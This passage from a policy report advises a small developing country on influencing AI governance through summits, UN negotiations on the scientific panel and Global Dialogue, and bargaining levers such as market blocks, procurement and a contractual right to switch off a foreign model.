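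DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a research lab at the Atlantic Council in Washington, lists other omissions. The endorsers did not agree on enforceable safety standards, a shared research agenda or a way of dealing with bias, surveillance or job losses. Civil society and workers' organisations were weakly represented. The endorsers also left out the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for all member states that was less than five months away. DFRLab concedes that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either. It thinks countries from Africa, Latin America and Asia shaped the tone at New Delhi, "if not yet the substance".

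Brookings called the event more of a trade show than a policy conference, but it found more safety work there than the declaration suggests. Yoshua Bengio presented the new International AI Safety Report, the successor to the study agreed at Bletchley. Several civil society groups held discussions on testing, where they repeatedly raised the problem that models advance faster than the tests available for them. An official from a small ministry could have learned a good deal at these sessions.

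### Bridgetown: safety first, without a negotiated text

Nine months later, Barbados and the UN held a one-day summit on AI safety. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier AI developer. The World Bank classes it as high-income, so this report does not count it as a developing country, but the UN lists it among the small island developing states. No Caribbean country had signed at Bletchley.

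The preparations were quick. The Barbadian outlet Nationnews reported on 31 October, 23 days before the meeting, that the country would host the summit (*Barbados to host international AI safety summit*, 2026). The UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). More than 250 delegates took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026).

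The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, built the summit around Guterres's proposal for a common framework for managing AI risk. A second roundtable covered access, inclusion and languages. The organisers left out military uses. They also drew on a call that Norway and Finland had launched for the control of frontier models. By then, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said afterwards that the summit had heeded this call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

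The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Others proposed shared regional pools of chips, and Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for capacity-building. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, so sending a delegate does not show that a government consented to the Call.

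Guterres asked the UN's member states to develop the risk management framework within a year, by November 2027. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would give countries the same basic safety measures and similar ways of testing, set standards and minimum rules on openness, have independent evaluators check the most advanced models, and help each country carry this out.

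Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. The deadline is ambitious, because member states have so far received only an invitation to begin discussions, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to continue pursuing the proposal.

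New Delhi and Bridgetown both ended with appeals to help poorer countries, but the help had different purposes. The New Delhi endorsers wanted more countries to develop and use AI. The Bridgetown organisers also wanted countries to be able to test models made elsewhere and to cope when something goes wrong. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Mottley argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, and wanted buyers to have the power to switch a model off. Bridgetown was a much closer fit for Country B, with its election and its chatbot.

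### Did wider participation push safety aside?

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that a meeting open to every country could lose its focus, as large international institutions often do. That seemed to happen as the number of signatories grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to 61 at Paris and about 90 at New Delhi, and the word in the summit's name changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact". Brookings gives this account some support, attributing the turn towards spreading AI to much of the world's desire to take part in the technology and fear of being shut out.

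The order of events fits less well with the idea that developing countries drew the summits away from safety. At Seoul, the organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, but only ten rich countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, fewer than at Bletchley. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the next summit, in Paris, abandoned the caution of the earlier ones. India co-chaired it, so a developing country had some influence, but France was the host. The best-known complaint about too much attention to safety came from the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, who spoke in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety".

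Small clubs haven't reliably kept their attention on safety either. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a process for getting AI developers to report how they manage risk. G7 leaders met in France in June 2026 and held a working lunch with technology executives, but their final texts did not mention that process, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* points out.

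The choice of host explains more. Velasco and colleagues themselves note that the series' loose format lets each host fit the summit to its national interests, industry and politics. They add that the first hosts knew more about advanced AI safety than later ones might. India used its summit to present its AI strategy and digital public services. Commercial interest mattered too. A British campaign petition, *The UK Must Lead on AI Safety at Global Summits* (2026), blames economic interests rather than the new participants for displacing safety.

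American policy also limited what any summit could agree. The United States supported government testing of new models in 2023, but by 2026 it rejected global governance of AI. A host that wanted an American signature therefore had good reason to write "voluntary" into the text, and the word appears under each of the seven pillars agreed in New Delhi. American policy better explains why the New Delhi commitments were weak than why the text left out risk, since the Bletchley Declaration was also non-binding and still mentioned catastrophic harm.

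Bridgetown is the clearest evidence against the claim, since a small island state and the UN drew a broad group of participants and put safety first. But it is an imperfect test because two rich countries, Norway and Finland, raised much of the concern about frontier models, and participants did not have to settle their differences because they negotiated no text. The political climate had also changed, and a summit held in Barbados in February might have looked more like the one in New Delhi. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the UN in September 2026 about the dangers of their own technology. During that month's General Assembly meetings, 135 leaders raised AI, up from three in 2017.

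The claim is partly right about India, which as host turned the series further towards development. It is much weaker for the roughly 90 endorsers, most of whom had little chance to change the agenda. A government that wants more safety on the agenda should pay more attention to which country hosts the summit than to how many countries attend.

### How the series picks its hosts, and proposals to change it

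No published rule decides who hosts, and Switzerland volunteered. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), published in January 2026, says that the government had prepared a Geneva summit in close collaboration with India and secured the funding, and that the final decision would come in New Delhi. Three weeks later, the Swiss president told a session of leaders in New Delhi that Geneva was ready and that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, according to Swissinfo. Any other country that wants to host must wait until at least 2029, so it should start talking to the Swiss and Emirati organisers well before then.

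Besides dividing the summit into two tracks, Velasco and colleagues proposed rotating hosting among regions, with countries in each region bidding and members choosing the host two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate the agenda as a "troika". A small permanent team would serve successive summits, and technical and ministerial meetings would take place between the annual summits. They also recommended regular contact with the UN, but the New Delhi endorsers did not adopt this in their text.

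Parts of this would help a small delegation. Two years' notice leaves time to find money and staff, and a permanent team could keep track of old promises, which nobody in a two-person office has time to do. The interim meetings would make attending harder, since each one means another trip.

The serious drawback is the membership. Velasco and colleagues suggest 15 countries and the EU for Track 1, the core group on frontier AI. China and India are the only developing countries among them, and no member is from Africa or Latin America. Since only Track 1 countries could host, rotation among regions would skip both. Switzerland, the 2027 host, isn't on the list either, so the rule would have excluded it.

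The memo also considers joint hosting, in which a richer and a poorer country could share the costs and the agenda but might deadlock if they disagree. The memo does not recommend this option, but Barbados and the UN have since used a version of it. For countries outside Track 1, joint hosting with a Track 1 member would be a better reform than rotation within a closed group. Always reserving one of the three troika seats for a developing country would also help, because it would guarantee developing countries a part in setting the agenda.

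### Host, co-chair, join or stay away

Hosting gives a government the most influence over the agenda, as India and Barbados found, but it is expensive. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main Geneva event at about 6 million Swiss francs, even though the city already has many diplomats and conference halls. A one-day special summit with a UN partner and online participation should cost much less, and the host doesn't have to wait for a turn in the main summit series. The host still needs a clear request to put to other participants. Barbados had one in Guterres's framework, but without a negotiated text it could only urge governments to act.

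Co-chairing a working group is the better choice for most small governments. At New Delhi the subjects of the seven groups became the seven pillars, so a co-chair could work on the content months before the leaders saw a draft. The role takes the time of one capable official, who must know the subject and stay with it. The results can be disappointing. The endorsers merely took note of most of the resulting initiatives, so a government should pick a group whose product it would use anyway. In August 2026 Switzerland invited governments, businesses, researchers and civil society to join events and consultations on the "Road to Geneva", and organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website. Country B's electoral commission could hold one on chatbots and elections with a local university.

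Joining a declaration requires little of a government and is seldom urgent. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, and the number of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration kept rising after the summit. Before signing, a government can take the time to ask what it would get in return, such as a place in a working group or access to test results. After signing, it can quote the text to companies and donors, but this is useful only if the text is specific. The New Delhi Declaration contains very little about safety that a government could quote. A government mainly worried about frontier models would make its position clearer by signing the Norwegian and Finnish call.

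Staying away from a summit makes sense when the text is already settled, the subject has little bearing on the country, and the same two officials could instead be preparing for a UN meeting where their country has a seat by right. The United States refused to sign at Paris and accepted a different declaration a year later, but other governments badly wanted its signature. Nobody would notice Country B's refusal unless it published its reasons or refused together with its neighbours.

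Country B should ask the Swiss organisers early in 2027 when they will circulate a draft for the Geneva summit, and send its proposed wording before then. It can wait for their reply before booking a flight.

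## Working through the United Nations and the scientific panels

Country B doesn't need an invitation to take part at the United Nations (UN). Each of the 193 member states has a seat and a vote in the General Assembly, whether or not it has an AI developer. But diplomats negotiate a resolution's wording for months before the Assembly meets, so a minister who arrives for the adoption can only accept or oppose the text.

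The best example on AI is the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August. Member states used it to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), whose 40 members assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. Successive drafts of the resolution are public, so anyone can compare what developing countries asked for with what they got.

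### How a sentence gets into a UN resolution

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, world leaders agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They did not settle who would choose the panel's experts, where the Dialogue would meet or what it would produce. Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the talks on these questions as co-facilitators. Co-facilitators chair the meetings and write the drafts, so they decide which proposals go into the text.

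Small states seldom negotiate alone at the UN. Most developing countries first agree a position in the Group of 77 (G77), which 77 countries founded in 1964 and which now has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the UN. Iraq read out the group's statements in 2025, but Kenya, which had set none of the agenda at Bletchley, negotiated for the group in New York. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) at the adoption thanked Kenya's delegation for eight months of work.

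Country B therefore first has to get its sentence into the group's position. That can be hard because the other members have their own priorities, but the co-facilitators can't easily ignore a sentence the whole group supports. The calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page shows when the opportunities arose.

| Stage | Dates in 2025 | What a small state could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
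| First consultations | 17 January, 19 February | Get its concern into the group's opening position |
| Elements paper, a list of ideas without legal wording | 28 February, with a meeting on 14 March | Ask for additions and deletions |
| Zero draft, the first full text | 19 March, with five readings to 12 May | Propose exact wording, paragraph by paragraph |
| First revision | 15 May, with three readings to 28 May | Defend what it had gained |
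| Second and third revisions | 4 and 24 June | Trade one demand for another |
| Fourth revision | 17 July | Object, within a day |
| Adoption | 26 August | Join the consensus, ask for a vote or explain its position |

The co-facilitators sent out the fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. They set the deadline for 1 p.m. the next day, a Friday, which was 8 p.m. in Nairobi (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). A mission that needed its capital's approval to object had very little time to compare the drafts, spot a missing clause and get that approval. At least one delegation presumably objected, because the final resolution differs from the fourth revision in several places, including a restored clause that developing countries wanted.

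The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus after nobody asked for a vote. If the talks had broken down, supporters could have put the text to a vote, and the G77 has enough members to win one. But a group that wins a vote may still need the losing side's money and cooperation afterwards.

### What developing countries won and lost

The G77 began in January by discussing the digital divide and asking that states' priorities be central to the Dialogue, which gave a co-facilitator little to act on. By 14 March the G77 was much more specific, answering the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) point by point and listing what it would reject.

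Its largest demand was for a plenary, a body of government representatives above the scientists, with a bureau elected by member states. The co-facilitators left this out of their zero draft. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, they proposed 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly.

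The first revision came much closer to the G77's demand. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a "Plenary on AI" that would meet twice a year and elect half of the committee appointing the experts. The second revision, three weeks later, dropped the plenary. Tony Oweke, who represented the G77's 134 countries in AI negotiations at the UN, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

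The other demands had mixed results. The table tracks them through the second revision (the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, 2025) and the third and fourth United Nations revisions.

| G77 demand | In the drafts | In the final resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plenary of governments | Present in the first revision only | None, but the panel's co-chairs hear states' views in the Assembly up to twice a year |
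| A role for states in choosing experts | "Due consideration" for states' nominations in the second and third revisions, missing from the fourth | "Due consideration" again |
| Balanced geography | Stronger wording and a limit of two members per nationality in the third revision; no nationality limit in the fourth | Both |
| Capacity-building | Two words, "capacity gaps", in the second revision; a full clause in the third, including high-performance computing | The full clause, without the fellowships that the group wanted |
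| Open funding | Public disclosure of contributions from the third revision | Public disclosure |
| A Dialogue that stays in one place | Alternation between Geneva and New York from the third revision | Alternation |
| A separate track for governments | One shared plenary with a government segment | The same |
| A clear outcome from the Dialogue | A declaration, then a chapter in a later review, then a resolution, then a negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" |

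The group did better on the aims of the two bodies than on who controls them. Its clauses on capacity-building and open funding first appeared less than three weeks after it lost the plenary. This looks like a trade, although the drafts don't record who proposed what. The capacity-building clause has no budget. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* criticised member states for acknowledging the gaps but deferring the solutions.

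### Forty experts and one recorded vote

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied.

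UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists the members' names and nationalities. Grouped by UN region, eight are from Africa, ten from Asia and the Pacific, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The other 15 are from the Western group, which includes Türkiye and has only about 30 of the UN's 193 member states. Seventeen of the 40 experts (about 43%) come from low- and middle-income countries, or 15 without the two from China. Such countries made up 36% of the signatories at Bletchley, so the panel's balance is slightly better. These counts use nationality, which may differ from where a member works.

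The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing ties to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. States voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one name and approve the other 39.

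Seventy-two member states recorded no vote. Some missions may have had nobody free that afternoon. A state can also lose its vote if it falls two years behind on its UN contributions. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get back under that limit. A small state that plans to vote should check whether it is behind on its contributions well in advance.

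### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act, although clear evidence may arrive too late.

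The panel's report covers much more than frontier AI. Its seven areas include education and agriculture, the economy, the environment, human rights and democracy, and child safety, so it covers the harms that critics found missing at Bletchley. It also covers AI's benefits. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the panel thought countries would not share these fairly without investment in infrastructure, skills and cooperation.

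The panel may only synthesise existing research. If nobody has studied chatbots and elections in Country B's main language, the panel has nothing to synthesise, however serious the problem is. The panel noted that the evidence governments rely on doesn't always reflect local realities, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A small, careful study from a university in Country B could therefore influence the next report more than a minister's complaint about the last one.

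Small ministries also had practical trouble using the report. It is 59 pages long and came out five days before the Geneva Dialogue. The panel published the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, although the elements paper had proposed publishing everything in all six. The panel has since begun publishing shorter thematic briefs, including one on capacity-building.

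### Independence and political legitimacy

Oweke thinks the panel will succeed only if it balances responsiveness to governments' priorities with scientists' freedom to report evidence that governments dislike. Governments are more likely to use findings from a body that they regard as responsive. The G77 had made the same argument for a plenary, which had precedents in the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, where governments help to choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers.

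The precedents also show the drawbacks of a plenary. Climate assessments take six or seven years and biodiversity assessments about three, and governments have found it increasingly difficult to approve the climate summaries. A six-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI. A plenary could also have let the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the frontier models, delay findings they disliked. Iran went further than the G77 and said that choosing experts must stay "firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press. On balance, developing countries probably lost less than they thought when the plenary was dropped.

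They did lose a proposed way to put questions to the panel. The co-facilitators had suggested in the elements paper that the Dialogue could propose subjects for assessment, but the final resolution has no such provision. States can give their views when the co-chairs come to the Assembly, and the panel can consult outside experts informally, but the panel doesn't have to reply in either case.

Governments mostly agreed on the separate problem of the experts' independence from companies. Oweke questions whether they can shield the experts from the influence of large technology firms, since four of the 40 have their main jobs at such firms in the United States.

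Member states also could not agree on the panel's working methods and left them unsettled. After the vote in February, Britain urged the panel's members to decide how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. A vague text can leave room for choices that states oppose, and the secretariat may be an example. The co-facilitators' zero draft named the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and two other UN bodies for the secretariat. According to Oweke, member states did not want to give that office the job. The final resolution refers only to capacities across the UN system, but the office coordinates the secretariat anyway.

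### The International AI Safety Report

The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley covers some of the same topics. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, and Balaraman Ravindran of India also belongs to both groups.

| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
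| --- | --- | --- |
| Who nominates | Anyone could apply, and states could nominate; the Secretary-General proposes and the Assembly appoints | 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each name one adviser |
| Who writes | The 40 members | Independent experts under the chair |
| Who can object | States can comment in the Assembly, but the UN does not review or approve the findings | Advisers can comment, but the writers have full discretion over the content |
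| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |

No government can veto a sentence in either report, but some have more access to the writers than others. Kenya named an adviser to the Bletchley report and can raise points with the writers through that person. A country outside the 29 has no such contact, but like any other UN member it can question the UN panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly.

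If Country B is worried about false voting dates in a local language, it has better prospects with the UN panel, because the panel's subject includes information and democracy. The Bletchley report is the better place for technical evidence on, say, how easily users can get round a model's safeguards. Since Bengio leads the work on both, a good study sent to one may well reach the other. For the same reason, agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

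### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* quotes Guterres as saying, "For the first time, every country has a seat at the table." Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, so at least 30 member states did not. Turnout was still nearly six times the number of countries at Bletchley.

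The two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had more influence than anyone else, because under the resolution the co-chairs identify the main topics and write the summary. This gave López, an ambassador from a small developing country, an equal share in setting the agenda. The co-chairs consulted widely beforehand. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

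Speaking at the meeting mattered much less. The timetable on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page gives the opening government segment two hours, enough for 60 speakers at two minutes each. In the afternoon, the session on AI's social and economic implications ran at the same time as the one on AI divides, so a delegation of one had to choose between them. During the preparations, the G77 had asked the co-chairs for travel support, but the resolution leaves this to voluntary donors.

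The Geneva dialogue produced a co-chairs' summary, published in September, rather than a negotiated text. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary's recurring themes included AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. The co-chairs observed emerging convergence on four points. One, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, was that countries need capacity as well as access. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

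The legal scholars Yohannes Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns found less agreement when they read the national statements. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), they point out that the G77 did not mention human rights, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. Uruguay had also delivered the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), so the same government raised human rights when it spoke for itself but not when it spoke for 134 countries. Group positions usually leave out subjects on which members disagree. Country B should join the group on subjects where members agree and speak separately on the rest.

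The scholars thought that universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on it, was the theme most likely to lead to commitments. They found very little in the statements about which forum should deal with dangers to peace and security. Guterres had raised safety first in his speech, calling for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of testing them.

### The American objection

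The United States let the 2025 resolution pass without a vote, but six months later, when the Assembly appointed the panel, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

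Uruguay replied for the G77 that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, answered the point about sovereignty by arguing that AI makes countries depend on one another and that they therefore need frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

The American objection is weak as a description of the resolution, since the panel may not recommend policies and neither body can regulate anything. It is more understandable as a worry about what comes next, given that Guterres has since asked for minimum standards on frontier models. The vote of 117 to 2 settled less than it seems to, because Washington can withhold money, staff and information however the Assembly votes. The Secretary-General has to support both bodies from existing resources and voluntary contributions, and most of the leading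 developers are American.

### The Security Council in September 2026

The Security Council also discussed AI. The Council has 15 members and can adopt binding decisions, which the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto. At a debate there a year earlier, members had disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national law, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

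In September 2026 the Council heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who urged governments to cooperate. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the session that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not receive standards that they had played no proper part in writing. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters account in Dunya News, also reports that Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the UN debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm.

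Both ministers made strong statements with two AI executives in the room, putting the complaint about Bletchley to the people best placed to act on it. But in Reuters' account, neither proposed a measure that the Council could adopt. An American veto would have been likely in any case, because President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". Most developing countries can make their views heard in the Security Council, but they have a better chance of changing a text in the General Assembly.

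### The text of 2027, and how delegations miss their chance

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Unlike the previous co-chairs, they must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) predicts that this task will shape all the preparations. The result will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

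The most common failure is a delegation too small to follow the talks. In 2025 the co-facilitators held 12 meetings with member states in under five months, while missions were also handling other negotiations. Neighbouring countries can divide up the meetings and share notes. It also helps if the government agrees in advance which clauses the mission must defend, so that a diplomat can break a silence procedure without waiting for a minister.

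Many governments also make statements, such as speeches about fairness in AI, without proposing wording that a co-chair could put into a document. Country B should propose a sentence, such as "testing of AI systems, before and after release, in the main languages of the countries where people use them". It should send this to both co-chairs, and to whoever negotiates for the G77 while the group is still forming its position, probably early in 2027. Country B should also decide beforehand which words it could give up.

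Governments that start looking for experts only when a call opens are usually too late. The last call opened on 25 September 2025, a month after the resolution, and closed on 31 October. That gave ministries five weeks to find a candidate, check for conflicts of interest and arrange a nomination. Each candidate competed with about 2,600 others for 40 places. The current terms end on 11 February 2029. If the Assembly keeps the panel, the next call will probably come in the second half of 2028, and Country B should have two or three names ready by spring 2028.

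## Building coalitions and using bargaining power

A sentence in a UN text changes little at an AI company unless some government can penalise the company for ignoring it. The American and Chinese governments can give orders to the leading developers, but other governments have to bargain with what they control: customers, public contracts, courts, data, minerals, sites for data centres and votes. These provide bargaining power only to the extent that the other side needs them, and a company can usually do without a small country fairly easily.

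### Customers, contracts and courts

The most direct threat a government can make is to close its market. A regulator can order a company to stop serving people in the country until it fixes a named fault, and internet providers can block the service if the company refuses. Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Both countries lifted their blocks within weeks, after receiving assurances about safeguards. Regulators in Europe were also pressing xAI at the time, so this result can't be credited to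 the two governments alone.

A block works best when the company can quickly fix the fault that prompted it. A small country that demanded a delay to a model's worldwide release would probably lose access to the model instead. Users can also get round a block with software that hides their location, and local firms lose a tool they may depend on. Blocking also risks retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hit American technology companies.

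Public purchasing is gentler, because a buyer can set terms without passing a law. A health ministry could refuse to pay for a model until the supplier provides results from tests in the languages its nurses speak. But one ministry's order may be too small to interest the supplier. Countries in Latin America and the Caribbean solved a similar problem by buying vaccines together, which they have done for more than forty years through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization. A regional fund for AI services could write one set of safety terms for all its members. It would not help when a model is free or is added to office software the ministry already has, because there would be no new purchase to attach terms to.

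Liability law decides who pays when a model causes harm. A country can write its own, but it also needs a court that will hear the case and a defendant with assets that can be seized. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, rejecting the company's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. That case concerned employment, but someone harmed by a foreign model would also have to establish jurisdiction first. They would then have to prove that the model caused the loss and collect the money from a company whose property is mostly abroad. A government can make collection easier by requiring the company to provide a local deposit or insurance before it sells anything in the country.

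### Data, minerals, land and votes

Brazil has used data as a bargaining tool. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. Meta suspended some of its AI tools in the country, then agreed to notify users and let them object, and the authority lifted the order at the end of August. But Brazil has more than 200 million people, and a developer would lose little by going without posts from a country of two million. Regulators also can't easily get data removed from a model already trained on it. Holders of data that isn't yet online, such as recordings in a language with few written texts, are in a better position because they can still refuse to share it.

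Mineral-producing countries can restrict exports to bargain for factories or revenue, but probably not for a role in testing AI models. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 to make companies refine it there, and attracted a great deal of mostly Chinese investment in smelters. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and moved to quotas that October. Neither government was trying to influence AI, and doing so would have been hard. The ore passes through refiners and component makers before any of it reaches a data centre, so the pressure falls first on firms that have no say over a model's safety.

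With energy and land, the host negotiates directly with the technology company. After residents of Cerrillos objected to the planned water use of a Google data centre, a Chilean environmental court partly revoked the project's permit in February 2024. That September, Google said it would restart the process with an air-cooled design. A company can take its project to a neighbouring country until construction begins, and once it has built and can't easily leave, it may already have a contract that fixes taxes and electricity prices for decades. The host therefore has to put its conditions in the original agreement, and it needs spare electricity to negotiate at all.

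Every UN member has one vote, and both leading AI powers have sought support. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that more than 120 states co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and more than 140 co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on capacity-building that July. A state that co-sponsors a resolution early can ask for a clause to be added in return. However, votes don't compel states to change their policies, and the United States did not change its policy after losing the vote on the UN Scientific Panel.

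### A right to switch off a foreign model

At the Bridgetown summit, Mottley was willing to go beyond voluntary promises. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" for a frontier developer's models in an emergency, and that the developer should pay for the damage if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. allAfrica reported her saying that the power to stop had to be "a condition of the sale".

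A condition of sale covers only what a supplier has sold, so a right to switch off a model is useful where the government, or a company it regulates, uses that model. If a criminal abroad runs an agent that attacks a bank in Barbados, the government has bought nothing it can switch off. It then depends on the bank's defences and the developer's willingness to act.

Suppose Barbados uses a foreign model, running on the supplier's computers in the United States, to process pension payments. One Friday night the model starts sending money to the wrong accounts. The government would need most of the following for Mottley's condition to help.

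| What Barbados needs | What it should arrange | What happens otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A named official can order a stop without first proving a fault | Lawyers argue while the payments continue |
| Speed | The supplier must act within minutes, day or night | The order waits until Monday |
| Reach | The stop covers other companies' products that use the same model | The model carries on inside the accounting software |
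| Money | No fees or penalties while the model is off | The finance ministry hesitates |
| Evidence | The supplier keeps the records and hands them over | Nobody can trace the payments |
| Its own switch | All traffic to the model passes through a server that the government controls | The government has to trust the supplier to stop |
| A substitute | Another way to pay pensions, already tested | The official doesn't dare to give the order |

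The government's own switch matters more than the supplier's promise. Its engineers could cut the connection before telephoning the supplier. They should also give the model a separate login with narrow permissions for each task, and cancel those logins when they cut the connection. Otherwise, payments the model has already queued may go out after it stops answering. If the model ran on servers in Barbados, the operators could turn them off. An open-weight model that the government downloaded has no supplier to call, but the government can stop its own copies, though not copies on other people's computers.

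If a foreign company withdrew its model, pensioners would still need their money on Saturday. A second supplier would help only if it used a different model and staff had already connected and tested its system. An open-weight model on local machines would probably be less capable, but no foreign company could withdraw it. For pensions, the cheapest substitute may be last month's payment file and two clerks who know how to use it. Barbados would need to rehearse working without the model, perhaps twice a year, because a government that has never done so will be reluctant to try it for the first time in an emergency.

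A supplier loses very little by stopping service to one customer, so even a country as small as Barbados has a fair chance of getting a supplier to agree to this term. Asking a developer to pay for the hacked bank is a much larger request. A developer that agreed to it in Barbados could expect the same demand everywhere else.

### The Finnish–Norwegian Call and the Paris Call

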